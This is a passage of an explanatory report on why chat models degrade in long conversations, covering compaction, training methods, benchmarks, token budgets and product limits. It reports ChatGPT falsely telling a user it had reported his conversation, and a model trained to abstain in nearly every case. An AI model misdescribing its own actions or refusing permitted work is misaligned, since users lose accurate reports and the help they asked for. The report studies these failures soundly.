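| Snowball | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |

For GPT-4o, the snowball recovered 18% of the loss between the original instruction and the sharded conversation, and the recap recovered 52%. For GPT-4o-mini, the snowball recovered 31% and the recap 44%.

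The recap has two advantages that a real service would lack. Whoever adds it knows which message is the last, as Laban and Hayashi point out. It also gives the model an extra attempt, which helps because only the best attempt counts.

The recap and the single message with all the pieces give the model the same information when it answers. The main difference is that the recap comes after the model's earlier attempts. GPT-4o still scored 14.3 points lower with the recap, and GPT-4o-mini scored 17.9 points lower. Restating the requests therefore solves only part of the problem if the old replies stay in the context.

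This supports Laban and Hayashi's advice that users whose chat has gone wrong ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new chat. ERGO automates much the same procedure. But in the single-message condition, the researchers had prepared and checked the list of pieces. A model that misunderstood the conversation may also misstate the user's requests, so it is worth reading the consolidated version before pasting it.

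Snowballing would also use many more tokens in a long chat. If every restatement stays in the history, the user's side of the imaginary chat reaches 505,000 tokens by turn 100, instead of 10,000. A service can avoid this by keeping only the latest restatement.

### Compaction in current products

According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers who use Claude can have their own software request compaction or set it to start when the input reaches a certain number of tokens. In both cases, Claude writes the summary on Anthropic's server. The developer can keep the last few turns word for word. If the developer's software requests compaction, Claude can write the summary in the background while the conversation continues. Anthropic recommends compaction for quality as well as space.

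In May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction* gave 150,000 tokens as the default trigger and 50,000 as the minimum. Its default summary instructions asked for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but did not specifically ask for the user's rules or restrictions, such as a nut allergy. Developers can replace these instructions, and the newer overview recommends doing so "when the default summary drops something a later turn needs", though a developer may learn what was needed only after a conversation has gone wrong.

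OpenAI also lets developers set a threshold at which its server compacts the conversation in the middle of a request. The result is encrypted, and the documentation calls it "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". It carries forward "key prior state and reasoning", but developers can't read it, so they would have to ask the model to check whether a particular fact is still there.

One documented gap is that compaction can drop tools the developer added during the conversation. OpenAI's server keeps these tools when it compacts automatically, but when the developer triggers compaction explicitly, the developer has to supply them again.

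In the Claude app, users on paid plans get automatic compaction if they have code execution switched on. Claude summarises earlier messages when the chat approaches the window limit, and the user may see a note that it is "organizing its thoughts". Anthropic tells users that the full history is preserved and that Claude can still refer to it. Compaction starts earlier in Claude Cowork, where Sonnet 5 has a window of a million tokens but compacts at 500,000.

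After compaction, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code reloads most of its startup material and rereads up to five files, so the model doesn't have to rely on the summary for them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, the institute's testing software, Inspect, compacts at 90% of the window by default. If the model has a memory tool, Inspect first warns it to save important content there.

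Other products leave more to the user. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* describes a university chat service where users switch compaction on, choose the threshold and can view the compacted messages. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site retelling a TechRadar article, reports that ChatGPT conversations can reach a maximum length, after which the user has to start a new one. It recommends asking for a summary and a starter prompt before then, because users can't see exactly how much room is left.

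All these thresholds are high compared with the lengths at which errors appear in experiments. With a trigger of 150,000 tokens, the imaginary chat would first be compacted at turn 297, and even with the minimum of 50,000 it would not be compacted until turn 97. In Şenol's bookkeeping conversations, accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns. Automatic compaction keeps a long chat going, but it comes too late to prevent such problems. A service can also compact before the threshold is reached, and Anthropic suggests doing so at natural breaks in the work, such as after every few support tickets.

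### Before and after compaction

*MIRAGE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested what models can still find at different points in a conversation. The researchers showed an AI assistant six charts and screenshots, stored versions of them in its files, and then lengthened the conversation with unrelated programming tasks. They saved the conversation at about 23,000, 50,000 and 80,000 tokens, and again after the first compaction, at about 100,000.

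At each point, they asked the same 200 questions, always starting from a fresh copy of the conversation. Half of the questions had an answer in the charts and screenshots. The other half looked similar but had none. The model had to say whether it could answer, name the source and give the answer. The table shows the percentage of answerable questions that the models got right:

| Model | Answer, 23,000 tokens | Answer, 80,000 tokens | Answer, after compaction | Answer and source, 80,000 tokens | Answer and source, after compaction |
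|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.0 | 44.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.1 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 18.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.0 | 5.0 | 44.8 | 1.0 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.0 | 38.4 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| InternVL3.5-20B | 24.7 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 13.8 |

Most of the open models' losses came before compaction, while the evidence was still in the conversation. Compaction then helped two of the models recover part of what they had lost. Liu and colleagues suggest that the summary brought some of the evidence back into view.

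Qwen3-VL-8B's combined score for answer and source, the main measure, also recovered from 18% to 44%, but mainly because the model got better at naming the source. Its share of right answers hardly changed. For five of the seven models, compaction changed that share by less than five points, which is too small a difference to mean much with about a hundred answerable questions.

The source still matters when the user needs to check the answer. At 80,000 tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right value for 47% of the questions but both the right value and the right source for only 18%. In one case, it correctly named the user in a fitness profile but listed no source, an error that would not show up if only the answers were scored.

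### When searching doesn't help

Liu and colleagues also tried to improve the results by telling the open models to search their stored material before answering. InternVL and Gemma could not produce search calls that the software accepted, so only the three Qwen models gave usable results.

At 80,000 tokens, the search instruction raised the share of correct sources by 33 to 78 percentage points and the share with both the right source and the right answer by 14 to 21 points. But it also raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-VL-30B tried to answer from about 20% to about 96%. Search results that were merely related to the question apparently made the model too confident that the answer was there.

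After compaction, the same instruction made all three models worse, lowering the share of responses with both the right source and the right answer by 8 to 26 percentage points. For one question about economic output, the search had returned the right chart before compaction, but the same kind of search returned nothing afterwards.

Liu and colleagues conclude that compaction damaged the stored evidence, but a service can summarise the text it sends to the model and leave the original files untouched. A search should then still find them. The empty result may therefore reflect how this software stores or labels its files. The researchers limit their findings to the models and software they tested, and they don't separate the quality of the summary from the behaviour of the search tool.

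They also tested three formats for summaries written by GPT-5. Attaching a source to each fact raised the share of correct sources from 79% to 95% for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with the default format. But better labels don't help much if the model misreads the value, and the share with both source and answer right rose only from 44% to 47%. For the other two Qwen models, that share fell.

### Summaries of summaries

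*MIRAGE* covers only one compaction, but a chat that continues for months can go through many, and each new summary has to preserve what the previous one contained. If a fact has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, and the chances are independent, it has a 53% chance of surviving six. At 99% per compaction, it has a 94% chance. A name that appears in every scene will probably last, while a restriction that the user stated once is more likely to be lost.

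*Why did Claude suddenly forget what had happened in a long chat?* (EshAlora, 2026), a user's account from October, describes a thriller that the author had played with Claude since August in a single chat of more than 6,000 messages. The chat went through at least six compactions. After one on 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 was missing events from a few scenes earlier and filled one gap with a wrong guess.

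The full text should have been available as a backup. After earlier compactions, Claude had received a system note saying that it could read the uncompacted conversation in a transcript file. This time, the file began at the compaction. Claude also tried to read the old messages through the app's history tool, but the tool blocked access because a safety classifier had flagged the chat. EshAlora had to retell the important events so that Claude could write them down.

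This is one person's report about one chat, and some of it relies on the model's description of its own tools. EshAlora could not tell whether the safety flag or a recent change to the app had cut off the transcript. Another long chat in the same project, without a flag, kept its transcript back to the first message, so the report doesn't show that compaction normally destroys the history. It does show that a stored copy is useful only if the model can open it, and in this case the app didn't warn the user that the model couldn't.

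## Can training make models more reliable in long conversations?

Besides cutting or rewriting the conversation history, a developer can train the model to perform better when the history is full of gaps and mistakes. Most published attempts use small open models and the sharded tasks of Laban and Hayashi.

### What single exchanges teach

Developers often improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Usually each problem is given in full in one message, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 while anything else gets 0. If a fact is missing and a guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing gets an average reward of 0.1 and asking for the fact gets 0.

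In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on maths problems in this way. The training strengthened the models' bad habit of answering straight away when a conversation began with an incomplete problem. Their final scores still rose, from 35.4 to 47.2 for the 7B model, probably because they had become better at maths.

Training on whole conversations doesn't remove this habit if only right answers earn a reward. In an experiment in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), such training reduced how often Qwen3-1.7B detected that information was missing, from 23.0% of cases to 17.4%.

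Training on single exchanges also gives a model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because the context contains none of its earlier replies. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to diagnose failed conversations, and it traced roughly 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies. The sample included only problems that the tested model usually solved when given them in a single message, so little besides the conversation history could explain the failures. The final answers resembled the previous reply about as closely in failed conversations as in successful ones, so the models were evidently not selective about what they reused.

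### Rewards for waiting and asking

Li, Chen and colleagues add a reward for holding back. Their method, RLAAR, works as follows:

1. The model first practises on complete problems, and the software records its average reward.
2. It then gets problems in two pieces, one per turn, with its own replies kept in the history.
3. In 90% of these conversations the user reveals everything, and a right final answer earns 1. In the other 10% the user withholds something, and the model earns 1 for ending with "Abstain".
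4. When the average reward reaches 80% of the level recorded at the start, the number of pieces goes up by one, to a maximum of five.
5. After that, the number of pieces varies at random.

The updates use a common algorithm called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two out of four attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If all four fail, the model learns nothing from them because their results don't differ. This would happen often if training began with long conversations, so RLAAR starts with easy ones.

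Training Qwen3-8B on 1,000 maths and 1,000 programming problems raised its average score on four sharded tasks from 50.6 to 60.6. Its average when all the pieces were in one message hardly changed (80.9 before, 81.4 after). After training, it recognised missing information in 73.4% of cases, up from 33.5%.

The two rewards are hard to balance. When the user withheld something in half of the training conversations, Qwen3-1.7B learned to abstain almost regardless of the question. It abstained in 92.8% of the cases where it should, but its sharded score fell from 58.8% of its score on the concatenated version before training to 27.4% after.

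ICPO rewards a wider range of cautious replies. A second model removes one or two conditions from a maths problem, and the model being trained earns a reward of 1 if it asks, hedges, discusses the problem or declines to answer. This raised the 7B model's score in conversations to 55.4, with no loss on ordinary maths. The paper reports an average improvement of 75% over the untrained models, but the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning is about 22%.

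In GRIL, a method from Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, the model gets the missing fact once it reports that something is missing, and then has to solve the problem. The reward for an incomplete problem is

0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0),

where n is the number of turns the model wasted before reporting the gap, taking the basic reward for each part as 1. A model that reports the gap at once and then solves the problem earns 1, and one that first makes a wrong attempt earns 0.85. Half of the training problems are complete, and a needless request for information on one of those costs 2 points, so always asking is a losing strategy.

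Training raised Qwen2.5-3B's success rate on incomplete arithmetic problems from 20.6% to 73.5%, but telling the untrained model that information might be missing raised it to 54.9%. On complete problems, training raised the success rate from 77.1% to 83.7%.

The simulated user in this experiment is unusually helpful. The model only has to write "insufficient information" to receive exactly the right sentence, so it doesn't learn to ask a good question. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real users may refuse, be unsure or give only part of the answer.

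Current frontier models still have trouble noticing gaps and asking targeted questions. HiL-Bench tests AI agents on this skill. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, lists Muse Wonder 1.0 in first place with a score of 79.7, compared with 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Learning from a clean version of the conversation

Waiting doesn't help when the user gives a complete request and later corrects it. The model had no reason to hold back, and its first answer is now in the history. Chen and colleagues therefore train models to overcome a bad history. Their method, RLSTA, uses conversations in which the model does worse than it would if it got the same information in one message. A right answer earns 1, and there is a small bonus for answers that the original model would consider likely if it had read only the clean request:

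bonus = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n) / G,

where p₁ to p_n are the probabilities that the original model gives to the n tokens of the answer, and G is the number of attempts per problem.

RLSTA training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 66.9 to 82.2 in conversations where users corrected wrong numbers one at a time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same conversations reached a slightly higher 83.6, but RLSTA beat it by one to two points on the other three models. After training, the models still followed their earlier replies closely in conversations that had been going well, and less closely in the others. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's score on complete maths problems fell slightly, from 78.2 to 75.4.

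Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, give the model more detailed feedback. They use two copies of it. One reads the sharded conversation, including its own earlier replies, and writes the final answer. The other, which stays fixed, reads the clean request and gives its own probabilities for each next token of that same answer. Training reduces the gap between them, which for one token is

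Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the probability that the first copy gives to token v, q(v) is the one from the fixed copy, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

In the snowball problem, suppose the first copy has already answered "three hours" and still gives "three" a probability of 80% and "five" 20%, while the fixed copy gives them 10% and 90%. The gap is 0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln(2/9) = 1.36, and it would be zero if both copies gave the same probabilities. Training reduces the gap by pushing the first copy towards "five". Nobody has to supply the right answer, but the method can't correct a mistake the model also makes with the clean request.

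After training on 6,000 maths conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 82.5 on sharded maths, up from 65.9, and stayed at 90.2 on complete problems. Its average on five other kinds of sharded task rose from 36.9 to 49.8, although it had not trained on them. The results for Qwen3-4B are harder to explain, because it gained 15.9 points on the other tasks but only 1.7 on maths, which it had trained on.

*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the replies in the middle of the conversation. For these, the clean version contains the user's messages up to that point, without the model's replies. It can't include the full request, because that would teach the model to use facts the user has not yet revealed. One update in five uses complete requests so that the model doesn't lose its ordinary skills.

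The table compares this method with others on Qwen2.5-7B, with results averaged over arithmetic, tool calls, database queries and Python. Each method had the same number of training steps.

| Training | Complete request | Sharded | Sharded, tool calls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 52.8 | 17.8 |
| Imitating example answers | 77.5 | 53.0 | 18.2 |
| Reward for right answers | 79.0 | 55.2 | 21.5 |
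| RLSTA | 79.4 | 57.6 | 24.5 |
| MAIGO | 78.6 | 66.1 | 46.8 |

The comparison may understate RLSTA's benefit. RLSTA raised this model's sharded maths score by only 6.5 points here, but by 22 points in its inventors' experiment, which used a different training set-up and different simulated users.

Zheng and colleagues also gave the untrained model its recorded conversations with all of its earlier replies deleted. This raised the average score by 16.5 points, while training raised it by 13.3. The scoring differed somewhat, but on these tasks a developer could evidently get about the same benefit by deleting those replies instead of training the model.

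That works because these tasks, unlike editing an essay, don't require anything from the earlier replies. A model trained only on such tasks might learn to disregard its earlier replies even when it needs them. Lin and colleagues didn't find this problem in one small test where the model had to use a result from an earlier reply, but they say that natural conversations remain untested.

### Which skills have improved

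The benchmark *MultiChallenge*, which Deshpande, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes tasks that do depend on the earlier replies. It tests four skills:

- **Instruction retention:** following an instruction from the first message throughout the chat.
- **Inference memory:** using details from earlier messages when the user doesn't mention them again, such as a nut allergy when suggesting desserts.
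- **Version editing:** revising a text or plan over several rounds.
- **Self-coherence:** staying consistent with earlier replies and not giving in to the user without good reason.

According to Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page, people edited machine-written conversations and kept only those that at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed. Each conversation has a yes-or-no question for marking the final reply, such as whether any of the desserts in it contains nuts. A judge model agreed with human markers 93% of the time when given these questions, but only 36% when it had to assess the whole conversation without them.

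When MultiChallenge launched, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. By March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 65.7%, and Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran (2026) wondered in *MultiChallenge Update* whether 66% was a soft ceiling. Three models have since scored higher. GPT-6.1 Sol leads the Scale Labs ranking with 82.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.7% and Muse Spark with 75.5%, though their margins of error overlap. Scale revised 54 tasks and changed the judge in early 2026, so the launch score isn't strictly comparable with the later ones.

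By March, models had improved most at remembering details, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.0%, and at continuing to follow instructions. Self-coherence and version editing lagged. The average score for version editing was about 38.5%, and the best model scored 57.5%. Every top-ten model scored above that average on each of the other skills.

Editing has probably improved since then. If the four skills count equally and GPT-6.1 Sol still scored 57.5% on editing, it would need to average 90% on the other three to reach its total.

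The two skills that lagged are the ones that depend most on the model's own earlier replies. To edit a third draft, a model has to keep most of it, make the changes the user asked for, and not bring back a sentence the user deleted from the second. Much of the research on training uses tasks where the model can safely ignore its old replies, so that research may do little to improve these skills.

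*MultiChallenge* has no single-message versions of its tasks, so a higher score doesn't show that conversation harms a model's performance less. The model may just be better overall.

### Will better models make context management unnecessary?

Training may make it unnecessary to cut or summarise the conversation history. The best evidence for this comes from a test by Lin and colleagues, who added a wrong solution to fully stated maths problems as if the model had written it earlier. The untrained Qwen3-8B's score fell from 90.2 to 33.0, while the trained version scored 89.3. When the wrong answer came as a hint from the user, the untrained model scored 63.1 and the trained one 88.3. Training can therefore make a model less sensitive to a misleading history, at least when the model can check that history against the problem.

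The opposing view is that any model will sometimes follow a misleading record, because it has to rely on the record for much of what it does. Newer models still lose accuracy when a task arrives in pieces. Of the five models that Li and colleagues tested for their study of neutral replies, GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, at 13.7 points. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete requests but lost 16.4 points, so general ability doesn't guarantee robustness. The rerun on GPT-5-era models also found a loss that was smaller but still large.

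Both views are partly right, depending on whether the context contains enough information to reveal the error. A model can recalculate a wrong sum if the user's numbers are still there. But if a summary lists eight guests and the message changing the number to ten is gone, even a model that read its context perfectly would plan for eight. Training can't solve that problem, although a well-trained model might ask the user to confirm the number.

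Training and context management can also support each other. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite a note of at most 256 tokens after every message and to answer from the note alone. They rewarded only a correct final answer. With these notes, Qwen3-4B's score on sharded arithmetic rose from 37.0 to 87.7. The note-trained models also scored 15 to 36 points higher than models trained on full histories when both had the full history.

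Some of the gain from 37.0 to 87.7 may come from the model learning to be brief. Qwen3-4B reasons at length, and Luo and colleagues limited its replies to 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 512 tokens, the untrained model scored 26.5.

Context management would be unnecessary for accuracy if a model did as well with its full, unedited history as with the best shortened version. Showing this would require tests with chats of a hundred turns or more, on both editing tasks and arithmetic. The errors in the history would need to differ from those in training, since a model may learn to resist only the kinds it was trained on.

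The opposing view would gain support if strong models kept following errors that the rest of the context plainly contradicts, and if the rate stopped falling as models and training improved. But a claim that this happens "sometimes" is almost impossible to refute. Even 300 independent tests without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. A 1% risk per turn still adds up over a hundred turns.

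## How should a chat service set a token budget and handle long sessions?

A chat service today has to decide how much history to send with each message. No general threshold exists, but a service can measure how much history is useful for its own users.

### Measuring the useful length

The test needs questions that stay equally hard while the history in front of them grows:

1. Write a set of final questions like those that users really ask, with a marking scheme for each.
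2. Prepare histories of several lengths for every question. Each contains the facts needed for the answer, and the rest is real conversation, including the model's own replies with their mistakes.
3. For comparison, put the same facts and question into a fresh chat as a single message.
4. Run every version ten times and score the answers from 0 to 100.
5. Plot the average score and the unreliability against the number of tokens.
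6. Set the budget at the longest context for which the lower confidence limit of the average still meets the service's requirement.

With Q questions, an overall average of x̄ and a standard deviation of s between the questions' own averages, the lower 95% limit is

x̄ − 1.645 × s / √Q.

Q is the number of different questions, so running the same question again does not increase it. Repeated runs show how much the answers to a question vary, but estimating how well the model does on questions outside the test requires adding more questions.

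The figures below are invented. They describe a service that tests 200 questions and requires an average of at least 90.

| Context (tokens) | Average | Standard deviation between questions | Lower limit | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh chat | 95.0 | 12 | 93.6 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 94.5 | 13 | 93.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 93.4 | 15 | 91.7 | 13 |
| 20,000 | 91.4 | 18 | 89.3 | 19 |
| 40,000 | 87.5 | 23 | 84.8 | 29 |
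| 80,000 | 80.6 | 28 | 77.3 | 41 |

The budget is 10,000 tokens. At 20,000 the average is still above 90, but the test can't rule out a true average below 90. With 800 questions and the same results, the lower limit would be 90.4 and the budget could double to 20,000. If the service also wants unreliability to stay below 15, it has to keep the 10,000-token budget however many questions it tests.

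If the service tests context lengths from shortest to longest and stops at the first failure, its risk of choosing a length where the true average is below 90 stays at about 5%, however many lengths it tries. If the fresh chat fails, no token budget will help and the service needs a better model.

The result depends on how closely the test histories resemble real chats. Harmless filler would probably make the budget too large, since it lacks the model's earlier mistakes and the outdated facts that a real chat collects. Building some histories from a few long turns and others from many short ones would also help, because if the scores differ at the same number of tokens, tokens alone are a poor basis for the limit. No budget of this size addresses the loss that Laban and Hayashi found when users reveal a request in pieces, because that loss appears by the second turn.

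### Three kinds of chat, three budgets

In the test so far, the needed facts were always in the context. Once a service enforces the budget, it has to remove part of any conversation that exceeds it, and that part may contain the answer. The service should therefore repeat the test on long conversations shortened by the method it actually uses.

The next table, also invented, shows lower confidence limits for scores after 50,000 tokens of conversation when the service drops the oldest turns. For companionship, the score measures how well a reply fits what the user has told the chatbot about their life.

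| Tokens sent | Factual help (needs 90) | Record-keeping (needs 98) | Companionship (needs 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 93 | 22 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 92 | 31 | 56 |
| 20,000 | 89 | 45 | 70 |
| 40,000 | 85 | 58 | 77 |
| 50,000 (everything) | 83 | 61 | 76 |

A small token budget works well for factual questions, which usually depend only on the last few messages. But it fails for a companion chatbot, which needs details from much earlier, such as a sister's illness that the user mentioned three weeks ago.

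No token budget is good enough for record-keeping, because cutting the history loses deliveries and corrections, and keeping it leaves the model to add them all up. The service should have a program keep the record and send the model the current state, so the token budget can be small. In Şenol's tests, this worked far better than sending the full history.

A companionship service also has to test safety over whole conversations, because an average score can hide one dangerous reply.

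A general assistant gets all three kinds of chat, sometimes in the same conversation, so a single budget will be wrong for many users. It would make more sense to set the budget by product or type of request. The service also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

### What a cap saves

In the imaginary chat from the first section, with a 2,000-token system prompt and 500 tokens per turn, the model processes about 2.69 million tokens over 100 turns. A cap of 10,000 tokens does not affect the first 16 turns, which use 93,600 tokens in total. The other 84 turns use at most 10,000 each, so the total is at most 933,600, at least 65% less than without the cap. If the service drops only whole turns, each of those 84 contexts is 9,600 tokens and the total is 900,000.

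Caching changes this comparison because OpenAI reuses earlier work only for the unchanged text at the start of a request. If a service drops the oldest turn every time, everything after the system prompt changes, so the service pays full price for 7,600 tokens at each turn.

The alternative is to cut the context less often but remove more each time. For example, the service could wait until the context would exceed 10,000 tokens and then cut it to 4,600. The context would then grow undisturbed for the next ten turns, and caching would work again. OpenAI offers such a setting for its voice and real-time service, where a retention ratio of 0.7 removes roughly the oldest 30% of the conversation at once. The disadvantage is that the model loses more of the history with each cut.

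The table uses the OpenAI prices from the first section, with $40.00 per million output tokens for summaries. It leaves out the cost of the answers.

| What the service does | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the full history | 2,685,000 | $21.48 | $1.57 |
| Caps at 10,000, dropping one turn at a time | 900,000 | $7.20 | $5.30 |
| Caps at 10,000, cutting to 4,600 when full | 683,000 | $5.46 | $0.93 |
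| The same, with a 500-token summary of the removed part | 763,800 | $6.27 | $1.15 |

With caching, the cap that drops one turn at a time costs more than three times as much as no cap. The deep cut saves 64 cents per hundred turns, or $640,000 over a million chats of that length.

Summaries use up part of the saving. This chat needs eight, and each costs about 2.8 cents, mostly for the 500 tokens of output. If the model also writes 1,300 tokens of reasoning before each summary, summarizing saves nothing compared with sending the full history.

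A cap saves less money when cached text is cheaper. On most recent OpenAI models, cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price, and the deep cut without summaries saves 55%. At a twentieth of the input price, the rate used in the table, it saves 41%. On Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges a fortieth, and the same cut would save 23%.

These costs apply only if the user replies before the cache expires. OpenAI keeps the cache for at least 30 minutes by default, and Anthropic's cheapest option keeps it for five. If a user returns the next morning to a chat of 51,600 tokens, the input for the first reply costs 52 cents, a third of the cost of the whole cached chat. With the cap, it costs at most ten cents. OpenAI also doubles the input price above 272,000 tokens for some business customers.

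For a chat that the user finishes in one sitting, cost is therefore a weak reason for a tight token budget, and accuracy is a better one.

### The limits on Bing chat

A service can also limit the number of turns in a session. The best-known example is from February 2023, soon after Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine Bing to early testers. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model", so it allowed only five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic and the service cleared the context.

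Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But many testers wanted longer chats back. Within about a week, the company raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). By the end of March, the limits were 20 per session and 200 per day (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit*, 2023).

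A hard limit reliably stops a conversation from going wrong for hours, and it needs no detector. But the number of turns is a crude measure, because five turns can contain five short questions or five long reports. Microsoft's announcement gave no error rates, so it is unclear whether five turns were any safer than ten. The limit affected few conversations, but the people in them probably had the most to lose from a restart.

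### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

None of the three large chat products has a limit as strict as Bing's. In early December 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* promised unlimited everyday text chats on the Free and Go plans, subject to safeguards against abuse. The promise covers how many messages a user can send, but older messages may no longer be available to the model. According to AI Toolbox, the oldest tokens drop out once a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the context window.

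When a ChatGPT conversation reaches its maximum length, it ends with a notice suggesting a new chat. Users quote this notice in *Issue with Conversation Duration Limit* on OpenAI's developer forum. Digital Today reports that the official documents give no figure for the maximum length.

Claude's automatic compaction usually lets a long chat continue, so usage limits are the main reason to start a new one. Paid plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly, and long conversations use up both faster. Anthropic advises users who are close to their limit in a long chat to start a new one. If a message is too big for the chat, users see an error notice with the suggestion to use smaller files or start a new conversation.

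Google has also replaced Gemini's fixed message limits with a quota based on computing power, according to Android Central's *Complaints worked*. Android Authority reports five-hour and weekly limits. One subscriber said that five prompts had used half of their allowance. After such complaints, Google capped the share of the quota that one prompt can use.

Quotas of this kind run out faster in long chats, which may lead people to start new chats sooner. But they are based on computing costs, not errors, so a user who pays for a larger allowance can continue a chat whether or not the answers are still good.

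### How long is Gemini's real window?

Google advertised a context window of up to one million tokens, or 1,500 pages, to subscribers of its Pro and Ultra plans. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, June 2026) reported complaints that chats in the Gemini app fell far short of this. One user accepted that the app could read a huge file with the first prompt, but estimated that it retained only about 16,000 tokens of the conversation itself, or 25 to 30 messages. Some users said that AI Studio, Google's developer platform, did provide the full window.

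Other users reported very different numbers. In *1M Token Context?*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone who used the app for long role-playing sessions said it began to forget at 150,000 to 200,000 tokens, about ten times as high.

Neither estimate proves that the app removes old messages, because a model can also overlook something that is still in its context. To help tell the two apart, the user could mention an unusual codename at the start of a chat, continue until the chat has about 20,000 tokens, and then ask for the codename in the same words. Current models rarely miss such an easy target in a text that short, so repeated failures would suggest that the message is no longer in the context.

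Simons asked Google about the gap and whether it would publish the chat window more prominently, but the article appeared without an answer. In July, Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the app, asked the public what still needed fixing and replied to ten requests he picked from more than 1,700 responses. The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026) doesn't mention the context window in its account of that exchange.

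A related forum thread, *Regression*, concerned customised versions of Gemini that responded to outdated parts of long conversations. A reply told app users to send feedback through the app because the forum was only for developers' products. One user later found the problem much improved. The thread does not explain the context window, and the complaints give users no figure to plan by.

### Ending a chat without losing the work

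A new chat gives the model a clean context, but the user then has to supply whatever still matters. The forum post *ChatGPT needs a one-click project handoff system when conversations reach context limits* lists what one subscriber's long project had accumulated by the time it hit the limit: the design, past decisions, fixes for earlier problems, files, technical constraints and the next steps. In *Can no longer even read conversations*, another user reports that chats that had reached their maximum length would no longer open. This may be a bug, but it shows why a user shouldn't keep the only copy of something important in a chat.

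A service can reduce these problems by warning users that space is running out while there is still room to ask for a summary. The software should give this warning, not the model. Models sometimes invent features of the product they run in, as ChatGPT did when it told Allan Brooks that it had reported his conversation, so a model's estimate of the remaining space may also be unreliable. Adler recommends giving models an up-to-date list of the product's features and regularly testing whether they describe those features honestly.

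The notice could also offer to start a new chat with a summary of the old one. Dartmouth's university chat service already does something similar. According to Dartmouth, messages that the model now receives only in summary appear in grey, and the user can open the summary, correct it or copy it into a new chat. Letting the user check the summary matters because the user is often the only person who would notice a missing detail, such as a nut allergy.

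A post on OpenAI's forum, *Feature request*, proposes a handover that links to the old conversation and lists current decisions separately from those the user has replaced or rejected. Separating them is a good idea because models have trouble with replaced values. But a list of rejected options would still be part of the new context, so it might be safer to leave it in the old chat and keep only the link.

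Gemini users can now import chat histories from other AI apps as ZIP files, as well as summaries written by those apps, according to Google's *ICYMI* (2026). This spares people a lot of explaining, but an imported history can include old errors.

For companion chatbots, a good summary may not be enough. Someone who has talked to the same character for months may experience a forced restart as the loss of a relationship, especially if the new chat keeps the facts but loses the tone. In the Stanford logs, declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations, so a hard limit would probably affect attached users more often than others. A companionship service should therefore announce limits long in advance, keep old chats readable, and never cut someone off during a crisis.

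Unlike the other rules, break reminders are meant to give the user time to sleep or talk to somebody else. A break doesn't change the context, so the answers after it will be no more accurate, and the service may have to pay to process the history again. For a person who spends 14 hours a day with a chatbot, a break may still help more than a better summary, though a reminder is easy to dismiss.

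### Memory across chats

Many chat products store facts from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, so a new chat doesn't always start clean. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026), a technology journalist describes a pretend stock portfolio set up with a chatbot for fun. Almost six months later, during planning for real investments, the chatbot brought up one of the pretend stocks and reported its gain. Another time, Gemini put a fictional country from an old writing project into a new project.

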